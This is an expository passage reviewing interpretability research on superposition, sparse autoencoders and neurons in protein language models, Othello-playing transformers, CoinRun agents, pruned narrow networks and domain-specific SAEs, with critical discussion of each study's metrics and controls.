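Unlike modular addition and board games, proteins don't have short, exact rules, but a network can still read them as text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. Part of insulin, for example, is written MALWMRLLPLLA.

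A protein language model is usually a transformer that learns only from amino-acid sequences. ESM-2 is a widely used family of these models. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) explains that about 15% of the amino acids in each protein are hidden during training, and the model predicts them from the amino acids on both sides. The training data don't include any protein's shape or function, yet another network, ESMFold, can predict shapes from ESM-2's activations. ESM-2 has a single task and about 20 possible answers, so it seems at least as specialised as Chess-GPT, which chooses among 32 characters.

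### Matching features to known biology

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied a small version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters, six layers and a width of 320. The researchers trained SAEs with 10,240 entries on each layer's activations, using 5 million proteins. They then compared the SAE entries with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what is known about each protein, often down to single amino acids. The concepts included active sites (the amino acids that take part in a chemical reaction) and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function).

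An entry matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. Simon and Zou first scaled each entry's activity to between 0 and 1, then tried five cutoffs for counting it as active and kept the best. They chose the matches on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also passed on another 25,000.

They calculated precision over single amino acids but recall over whole domains, counting a domain as found if the entry was active anywhere in it. This avoids penalising an entry for being more specific than the database. One entry was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02 when calculated over amino acids, but both are 1 when recall is calculated over domains.

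The threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient. An entry that is active in every example of a domain passes if just over a third of its active amino acids are inside that domain. A match therefore shows that an entry is related to a concept, but not that it is monosemantic.

Simon and Zou used the same method to score the 320 numbers in each layer's activation vector, which they called neurons. As a control, they shuffled the network's weights and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations. The table gives the highest counts they reported.

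| Units | Number per layer | Units matched in one layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE entries | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| "Neurons" | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE entries, shuffled network | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou consider the gap between SAE entries and neurons strong evidence that ESM-2 stores most concepts in superposition.

### Is the comparison fair?

The SAE had 55 times as many matching units, but it also had 32 times as many units in total. About 25% of its entries matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. Many entries also matched the same concept. If 2,548 entries share at most 143 concepts, each concept has at least 17 entries on average, so feature splitting probably explains much of the count.

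The number of concepts is a better comparison, because splitting a feature doesn't add a concept. The SAE still has an advantage, since each concept has 10,240 entries it could match, compared with 320 neurons. But a large dictionary alone isn't enough to match the Swiss-Prot concepts. SAEs trained on the shuffled network had hundreds of entries for single amino acids, which they could get from the input letters, but none for those concepts.

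This control doesn't show how well 10,240 arbitrary directions would do in the trained network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this kind on two ordinary language models, using SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values. When only the best single entry was used to detect a property, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons. Each setting had only three training runs, so the test may have missed real differences in the other nine. Still, part of an SAE's advantage over neurons could come from having more directions to choose from. Repeating this test on ESM-2 would show how large that part is.

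Two other choices favoured the SAEs. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one that best matched the concepts, but they had only one set of the network's own neurons to test in each layer. They also counted a neuron as active only when its value was high, so a neuron that represented a concept with a strongly negative value would not match it, even if it did so every time.

The larger problem is that these "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, not units of an MLP layer, so there was little reason to expect them to correspond to concepts.

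There are also fewer matched concepts than dimensions, so a layer with 320 dimensions could give each of 143 concepts its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If those directions didn't line up with the 320 entries, the entries would look polysemantic without any superposition.

Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the SAE entries across the six layers, so the case for superposition depends on whether the other entries also represent features. Many of them seem meaningful. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe a sample of 1,200 entries and use the descriptions to predict each entry's peak activity on new proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.72. A layer has more features than dimensions if at least 321 of its entries represent independent features.

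It is hard to tell how many of these entries are independent. Setlur and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same version of ESM-2 and tested whether the local shape of the protein chain could predict where each entry was active. Some entries with the same database label were active on differently shaped parts of the chain, so treating them as copies of a single feature would miss real biological differences. However, an SAE can divide one feature by shape, so this doesn't show that the network represents each shape separately.

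### How MLP neurons compare

*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) includes ESM-2's actual MLP neurons in its comparison. The study used 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, InterPLM's published SAEs, and one layer from each of two sizes of ESM-2. For every concept, it selected the best single unit of each kind on half of the proteins and tested it on the other half.

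Their score, AUC, is the probability that a unit ranks a random amino acid with the concept above a random one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Either high or low values could indicate the concept, so negative values were not a disadvantage.

| Best single unit | 8 million parameters | 650 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| SAE entry | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Residual stream entry | 0.833 | 0.872 |

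The MLP neurons did better than the SAE entries in the smaller model and worse in the larger one. The differences are small, with overlapping confidence intervals, and neither is close to the gap between 143 concepts and 15.

Much of the disagreement may come from the scores. Suppose a concept applies to 1% of amino acids, and a neuron is active on 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Its AUC is 0.85, but its ordinary F1 score is about 0.14 because most of the amino acids it picks out don't belong to the concept. AUC can therefore be high for a neuron that mixes the concept with many other things. It can also be low for a very specific SAE entry. The entry for tyrosine recombinases, which had an F1 score of 1 under Simon and Zou's rules, would have an AUC of about 0.51 because it is inactive on almost all of the domain.

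Hinjos and Urcelay also tested units from a diffusion model trained to generate realistic ESM-2 activations. Its best single units scored 0.903 and 0.932, higher than all three kinds in the table. But for most concepts where such a unit beat the best SAE entry, a probe that combined 20 SAE entries did just as well, so the SAE had the same information spread over more entries. Single-unit detection scores are therefore a poor guide to how many features the network represents.

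There is also evidence that some MLP neurons in protein models are easy to interpret. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two newer models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a hidden amino acid when a similar stretch occurs elsewhere in the same protein. They identified the attention heads and MLP layers that matter most for this task. Keeping only about 3% of the neurons in those MLP layers preserved most of the performance.

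The important neurons most often matched a single amino acid, followed by groups of amino acids that commonly replace one another in evolution. Others responded to repeated stretches. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that neurons are often interpretable without an SAE. But they examined only 1.7% of ESM-3's neurons, selected for one task, and assigned each to its best-matching concept. A neuron could still match the amino acid leucine well even if it also responded, less often, to an unrelated domain.

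These results fit the toy networks, in which the most important features tended to have their own neurons while other features shared neurons. A single amino acid is a common and useful feature, whereas most protein domains are rare. Hinjos and Urcelay left single amino acids out of their concepts because amino acids are easy to detect. Scoring both kinds of concept on the same neurons would test this explanation.

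*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) gives a label to every neuron in several sizes of ESM-2. A language model wrote each label from the proteins that activated the neuron most strongly. One neuron's label is "high charge at pH 7 and a significant fraction of beta-sheet structure", which could describe one feature or two. Increasing the activity of neurons with a chosen label usually changed generated proteins in the expected direction, while randomly chosen neurons had no consistent effect. The labels are therefore useful, but they don't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because they are based on its strongest activations.

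### A small alphabet doesn't make a simple domain

The modular addition network has a vocabulary of 113 numbers, more than five times the number of standard amino acids, but it needs only ten directions because one rule covers every pair of numbers. No comparably short rule predicts a hidden amino acid, which can depend on the protein's family, its shape, and distant parts of the chain that touch when it folds. The 20 letters are only a notation for sequences shaped by billions of years of evolution, much as Chess-GPT's characters are a notation for chess.

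The model can also use the same input letter differently depending on context, as it does with G, which stands for glycine. Simon and Zou found three SAE entries for glycine in collagen, a structural protein in which glycine occurs at every third position. When they increased these entries' activity on one glycine and left the rest of the sequence unchanged, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three places later. Entries for glycine in general affected only the edited position.

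DNA has only four letters, but a model trained on it can still learn complex features. Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE on a small model of human DNA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*. Some entries responded to single letters, and others to short patterns where proteins attach to DNA and help control genes. The entries for the patterns were fairly precise but missed many examples. Guan and colleagues didn't compare the entries with neurons, so their evidence that the domain is varied isn't evidence of superposition.

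Many protein features are very rare. Only 45 of the 25,000 proteins in Simon and Zou's test set were tyrosine recombinases, or 0.18%, and the matching entry was active on only two amino acids in each domain. Features of different protein families also seldom occur at the same place in a protein. In the toy networks, rare features that seldom occurred together could share dimensions with little interference. Superposition should therefore benefit protein models, though counting matches with database concepts doesn't prove that they use it.

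A small network may represent only some of this variety. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two types of SAE on ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Out of 476 concepts, one type matched 72 in the small model and the other matched 95, while each matched 233 in the large model. Every SAE had 20,480 dictionary entries, so dictionary size can't explain the increase. The larger model probably represents more concepts, or represents them in a form that SAEs can separate more easily.

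The larger model is also wider, so these counts don't show whether it has more features per dimension. In Hinjos and Urcelay's comparison, the best MLP neurons were slightly worse at detecting concepts in the larger model, so the extra width did not make them cleaner by that measure. One possible reason is that the larger model uses its extra neurons for finer distinctions. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers one layer in each model.

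Training data may affect which features get their own neurons. ESM-3 was trained on protein sequences, shapes and functions, while ESM-C was trained only on sequences. Among the neurons that mattered for repeats, Pomerants and colleagues found several in ESM-3, but none in ESM-C, that respond to glycine and proline, two amino acids that tend to disrupt spiral sections of a protein. They suggest that the additional data may explain the difference. But ESM-3 also has more than twice as many parameters, so testing this would require training models of the same size on different data.

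## What happens when the training data are made narrower or wider

Results from toy networks suggest that narrower data leave fewer features to represent, but also make the remaining ones more common and free capacity for finer distinctions. A direct test would be to train the same network on broad and narrow data and compare the number of features per dimension. Several experiments have varied the breadth of the data, but none measured superposition, so they give only indirect evidence about it.

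### One Othello-like game or two

In *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), transformers learned either one game or an equal mixture of two. Like Othello-GPT, they all had eight layers and a residual stream of width 512. The single-game networks trained on 20 million random games, and the mixed networks trained on 20 million of each kind.

The games were ordinary Othello, which the paper calls Classic, and three variants. NoMidFlip has the same opening position and rule for legal moves as Classic, but a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. DelFlank has a different opening position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Iago is Classic with scrambled tokens, so the token for one square in Classic stands for a different square in Iago.

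The researchers scored each network's predictions by

α = 1 − D(P‖Q)/D(P‖U),

where P gives the correct probabilities for the next move, Q gives the network's probabilities, and U gives every move the same probability. D measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect network scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

| Game | Trained on this game only | Trained on a mixture |
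|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.995 | 0.991–0.992 |
| NoMidFlip | 0.988 | 0.983–0.984 |
| DelFlank | 0.997 | 0.995–0.996 |
| Iago | 0.994 | 0.991 |

Adding a second game therefore lowered performance only slightly, by at most about 0.5%, although Classic's shortfall from a perfect score grew by more than half, from 0.005 to at least 0.008. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, and the differences are not much larger than the stated uncertainty, so the drop is weak evidence that the mixed networks lacked capacity.

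They then trained separate probes for each game on the mixed networks, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". For each fact, such as "C3 is mine", they compared the probe directions in the two games. They also looked for the single rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best aligned the two sets of directions.

| Directions compared | Average cosine similarity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
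| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Rotating a set of directions doesn't change the angles between them, so a high score after rotation means that both games' directions have the same arrangement. Random directions reach 0.68 because they are nearly at right angles to each other in a space with so many dimensions, and any set of directions at right angles can be rotated exactly onto any other set of the same size. Iago's 0.98 should therefore be compared with 0.68 rather than with 0.

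To test whether the network uses these directions, Chawla and colleagues changed the stored board by adding a probe's direction to the activations at all eight layers. Directions from the other game's probe worked nearly as well as directions from the probe for the game being played, even for Classic and DelFlank. They conclude that the network uses one representation of the board for both games.

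Another explanation is possible for DelFlank. If two directions have a similarity of 0.67 and equal lengths, adding the wrong one still pushes the activations 67% as far along the right one. The edits multiplied each direction by five and applied it at every layer, so two-thirds of the intended push may have been enough. The paper acknowledges that edits this strong may go further than necessary. Weaker edits at a single layer would better test whether the directions are interchangeable.

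The evidence for sharing is stronger for NoMidFlip, where the directions nearly coincide. The network shared directions because most of the board is the same in both games, not because it lacked space. Two separate boards would need at most 256 contrasts, which would fit at right angles in 512 dimensions. The number of features therefore need not double when the number of games doubles, or halve when a game is removed.

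### Whether two boards use the same dimensions

The similarities between matching directions don't determine how many dimensions the two games use together. Suppose the directions for two facts in one game are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). If the directions for the matching facts in the other game are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), each matching pair has a similarity of 0, yet both games use the same two dimensions. If they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), both similarities are again 0, but the games use four dimensions in total. A rotation would raise the similarities to 1 in either case.

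The results for Classic and Iago are consistent with either arrangement. In a second experiment, a single rotation, applied to the activations from a Classic game at any of the first seven layers, made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, α was −2.9, far worse than guessing. This shows that the relation between the games holds for the whole activation vector, not only for the probes, but it does not determine the number of dimensions.

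Principal angles, which compare whole subspaces instead of matching pairs of directions, could answer the question. Chawla and colleagues report them only for Classic and NoMidFlip, and only for one square at a time. Another test would be to erase all of Classic's board directions and check whether a new probe can still recover the Iago board. Singh and colleagues used this method to look for spare copies of the board in Othello-GPT.

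### Features for telling the games apart

Some move sequences are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For these sequences, the best prediction combines the legal moves on both boards, weighted by how likely each game is. A network that represented only one board and had no information about which game it was playing would get these cases wrong.

The mixed network distinguishes the two games mainly on the squares where their boards tend to differ. The more often a square's state differs between the games, the less similar the games' directions for that square are. In the last layer, the frequency of these differences explains 95% of the variation in similarity across squares. The MLP in layer 4 also writes information that distinguishes the games, almost entirely on the squares where their boards differ, and an attention head in layer 5 passes this information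 on.

Removing this small circuit hardly affected most predictions. The total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The second game therefore added features, though probably far fewer than a second complete board would need.

Classic and DelFlank are much easier to tell apart. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 would still be legal in both games at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On such sequences, legal in both games, the layer 5 probe for the Classic board was about 99% accurate, while the probe for the DelFlank board was 67% accurate. Adding a direction for "this is DelFlank" in layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, so the network had partly suppressed a board it could otherwise compute.

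This pattern fits the toy models. The network represents the two boards separately where they differ if both often matter at once. When they almost never matter together, it can represent one at a time, and their features could share dimensions with little interference. But Chawla and colleagues studied directions in the residual stream and did not test whether individual neurons respond to one rule in Classic and an unrelated one in DelFlank. Such neurons would be polysemantic in the mixed network but could be monosemantic in a network trained on either game alone.

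### More levels, clearer features

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) varied the training data within a single game, CoinRun, in which a character has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random. The researchers trained convolutional networks of the same architecture and width on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels.

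They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the method McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, to a layer with 32 channels and extracted eight patterns that affected the network's estimate of its chance of success. Most patterns were close to single channels, so they are a reasonable stand-in for neurons. Two researchers judged what share of the patterns was interpretable in each of two networks per training set. The table gives the average and range of these four ratings, along with the networks' average success on new levels.

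| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable patterns | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to form if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough. The diversity must also be of the right kind. CoinRun varies where objects appear, but not the basic rules, and it has only a handful of visual patterns. They found interpretable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers, which locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to memorise particular arrangements of colours, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to understand.

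With only 100 training levels, a network can do well without recognising objects in general. One such network appeared to have memorised how long each level takes, and its patterns focused on irrelevant background objects. Training on more varied levels makes memorisation less useful and favours features that work on any level.

The evidence for the hypothesis is limited, and Hilton and colleagues call it "highly unproven". The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They also disagreed widely, giving one of the 100-level networks scores of 52.5% and 8.75%. When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points but the ratings didn't improve, so better generalisation doesn't always come with clearer features.

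Raters considered both whether a pattern had one meaning and whether its effect on the network's estimate made sense. A background object should have no effect, so a channel that responded only to one background shape could get a poor rating even though it would be monosemantic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that narrow data produce strange features than that they produce polysemantic neurons.

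It also narrowed the data in a different way from the one the toy models' predictions concern. Cutting the number of levels from 100,000 to 100 makes memorisation easier but leaves the game with the same coins, enemies and buzzsaws. A network that memorises could store many very sparse features in superposition, as Bereska and colleagues suggested for modular addition before grokking. Removing whole kinds of object while keeping many random levels would more closely test the expectation that specialists have cleaner neurons.

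Even the network trained on varied levels had some mixed patterns. The one that detected coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which shows that the character is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so their position distinguishes them from the square. The toy models predict this kind of sharing for features that don't interfere, but the factorisation can't detect superposition here, just as it couldn't in AlphaZero.

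Other patterns had a more specific function. When the researchers edited the network's weights to remove the pattern for buzzsaws, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses from other causes barely changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised that share to 32.20%, so the network had other ways to detect them.

### Championship games and random games

Li and colleagues trained two copies of Othello-GPT with the same width, one on random games and one on championship games, whose players choose moves to win. The championship games cover a narrower range of positions, but there are also far fewer of them, about 112,000 for training compared with 20 million random games.

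Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested both networks using only their predictions. In the compression test, they took two openings that lead to the same board, sampled 30 continuations after the first, and checked whether the network also accepted them after the second. In the distinction test, they took two different boards and checked whether the network recognised continuations that are legal on only one of them. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and recorded how often the whole game stayed legal.

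| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of move is illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear board probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression score | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The compression score exaggerates the difference, because a single rejected continuation makes a board fail. If each of the 30 continuations had an independent 10% chance of rejection, only 4% of boards would pass. The distinction score also penalizes the championship network for giving legal but weak moves a probability below the 1% cutoff, which is reasonable for a network trained on championship games. The replacement test is more convincing, because it shows that the network makes illegal moves after small departures from normal play.

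Cao and colleagues take these results to mean that the championship network probably memorises patterns in move sequences. If so, it may represent the same board differently depending on how the game reached it, which would add features instead of removing them. The championship data may also require more features for strategy. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time to see which ones affected the predicted move. The random-game network depended mostly on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship network also depended on many others.

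Both observations suggest that a narrower set of games can lead to more features. Neither study counted features or measured superposition, and the comparison is harder to interpret because the number of games also differed. The Othello network trained on only 640,000 games made illegal moves about as often. Training a network on 112,000 random games would show how much of the gap comes from having too few examples.

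Vafa and colleagues provide some evidence that the variety of training data matters separately from its quantity. They trained transformers on directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes had a distinction recall of 0.20. A much larger network, trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, reached only 0.24. A network of the same larger size trained on 91 million random walks reached 1.00. There were about three times as many random walks as routes in the second set, but the earlier tenfold increase had made little difference, so the variety of the walks is the more likely reason for the improvement.

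### Training a narrow network directly

Narrow data can also prevent a network from learning its task at all. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed this with parity, meaning whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Four of the input bits were switches, each assigned to its own group of four other bits. With one switch on, the network had to give the parity of that switch's group. With all four on, it had to give the parity of all 16 grouped bits.

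The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. When they trained only on the 16-bit task, none of 40 runs learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training data also included the four simpler tasks, 27 of 40 runs learned the 16-bit task. A fifth of the examples in the mixture were of the 16-bit task, so the networks trained on that task alone received up to five times as many examples of it.

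A likely explanation is that the first layer learns from the simpler tasks to compute the parity of each group. The second layer then only has to combine four results instead of finding a pattern in 16 bits. Because the broader data add features that the narrow task can use, a network trained on all the tasks may handle one of them with simpler parts than a network trained on that task alone.

Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that many specialists don't need broad data. Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, for example, each learned only from moves in its own game. A chess game includes both easy and hard predictions, which may provide the gradual training that the 16-bit task lacks. The networks had the same width in both conditions, but the experiment measured learning and did not measure superposition.

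### Cutting a narrow network out of a broad one

If each skill in a broad network had its own neurons, a researcher could make a specialist by removing the neurons for the other skills. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks. Each family had three simple tasks and one that combined them. They then removed neurons one at a time and found that some mattered for tasks in both families.

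They then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one family's combined task, with brief retraining to repair the damage. In many networks, they could still recover some performance on the other family's combined task, but in others that skill was gone. The result varied with the network's width and random starting weights, even though the tasks were the same.

This sharing need not be superposition. There were only eight tasks, and nothing in the training encouraged the network to keep them on separate neurons. The two families also never appeared together in an example, so a neuron that served both would cause little interference. The chance pairings that Lecomte and colleagues studied could produce the same result.

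Further training made the skills easier to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained on one family's combined task and added the penalty

R = Σ_g √(Σ_i θ_i²),

where each group g contains the weights of one neuron. Two neurons whose weights have lengths 3 and 4 add 7 to the penalty, while one neuron whose weights have length 5 adds only 5, although the sum of the squared weights is the same. The penalty therefore favours using fewer neurons. After this training, the researchers could remove more neurons, and they could no longer recover the other family's task. Since they narrowed the data and added the penalty together, the experiment doesn't show how much narrow data would have achieved alone.

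They also made specialists that recognised only even handwritten digits. Starting with a network that had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits, they could reliably prune it to fewer than 25 hidden neurons while keeping 97% accuracy. Networks of that size trained from scratch on even digits didn't reliably reach this accuracy. The experiment changed the network's width as well as its task, so the specialist may have had just as many features per neuron as the original.

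Results from a language model are harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in Python code, removing both neurons and dimensions of the residual stream. Removing the parts with the lowest estimated importance worked better at first than removing parts at random, but the difference disappeared after retraining. The researchers suggest that the model has no clearly separate set of "Python neurons". However, the importance estimates for residual stream dimensions correlated at only 0.05 with the measured effect of removing them, compared with 0.80 for neurons, so choosing dimensions by estimated importance was close to choosing them at random.

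### Narrowing the dictionary's data instead

A researcher can also leave the network unchanged and train an SAE on text from one domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, did this for two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs with the same dictionary size. The medical SAEs also learned more specific medical features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

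O'Neill and colleagues explain the improvement by the dictionary's limited number of entries. If medical text makes up 1% of an SAE's usual training data, and a feature is present in one medical token in 1,000, then it is present in only one token in 100,000 overall. An entry for it would reduce the average error very little. Training the SAE only on medical text makes the feature 100 times as common and an entry for it 100 times as useful, but doesn't change how compressed the feature is inside Gemma.

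*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) gives a reason to expect such gaps in general dictionaries. In that study, a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of an SAE's error vector, and the unpredictable part contained fewer features still to be learned. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes an earlier method that also used specialised SAEs to find rare concepts that a general dictionary misses.

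*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to adapt a general SAE to a single domain. One method kept the SAE and trained 1,024 extra dictionary entries to reconstruct its errors on that domain. Another retrained the whole SAE on the domain. The table gives the share of variance explained for United Nations debates in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B.

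| Dictionary | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| General SAE with 1,024 extra entries | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| SAE fully retrained on UN debates | 0.515 | 0.850 |

The fully retrained SAE became much better at describing the debates and much worse at describing everything else. All three rows use the same language model, with the same width and the same superposition, if any, so the scores measure how well each dictionary fits the text, not how cleanly the model represents it.

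The breadth of an SAE's training data matters when comparing specialist networks with general ones. An SAE for a chess network usually trains only on chess, while one for a language model usually trains on many kinds of text. The chess dictionary could therefore look more complete simply because it has less to cover. Training both dictionaries on activations from the same chess games would make the comparison fairer, but it would reveal little about how the language model's chess features overlap with features that those games never activate.
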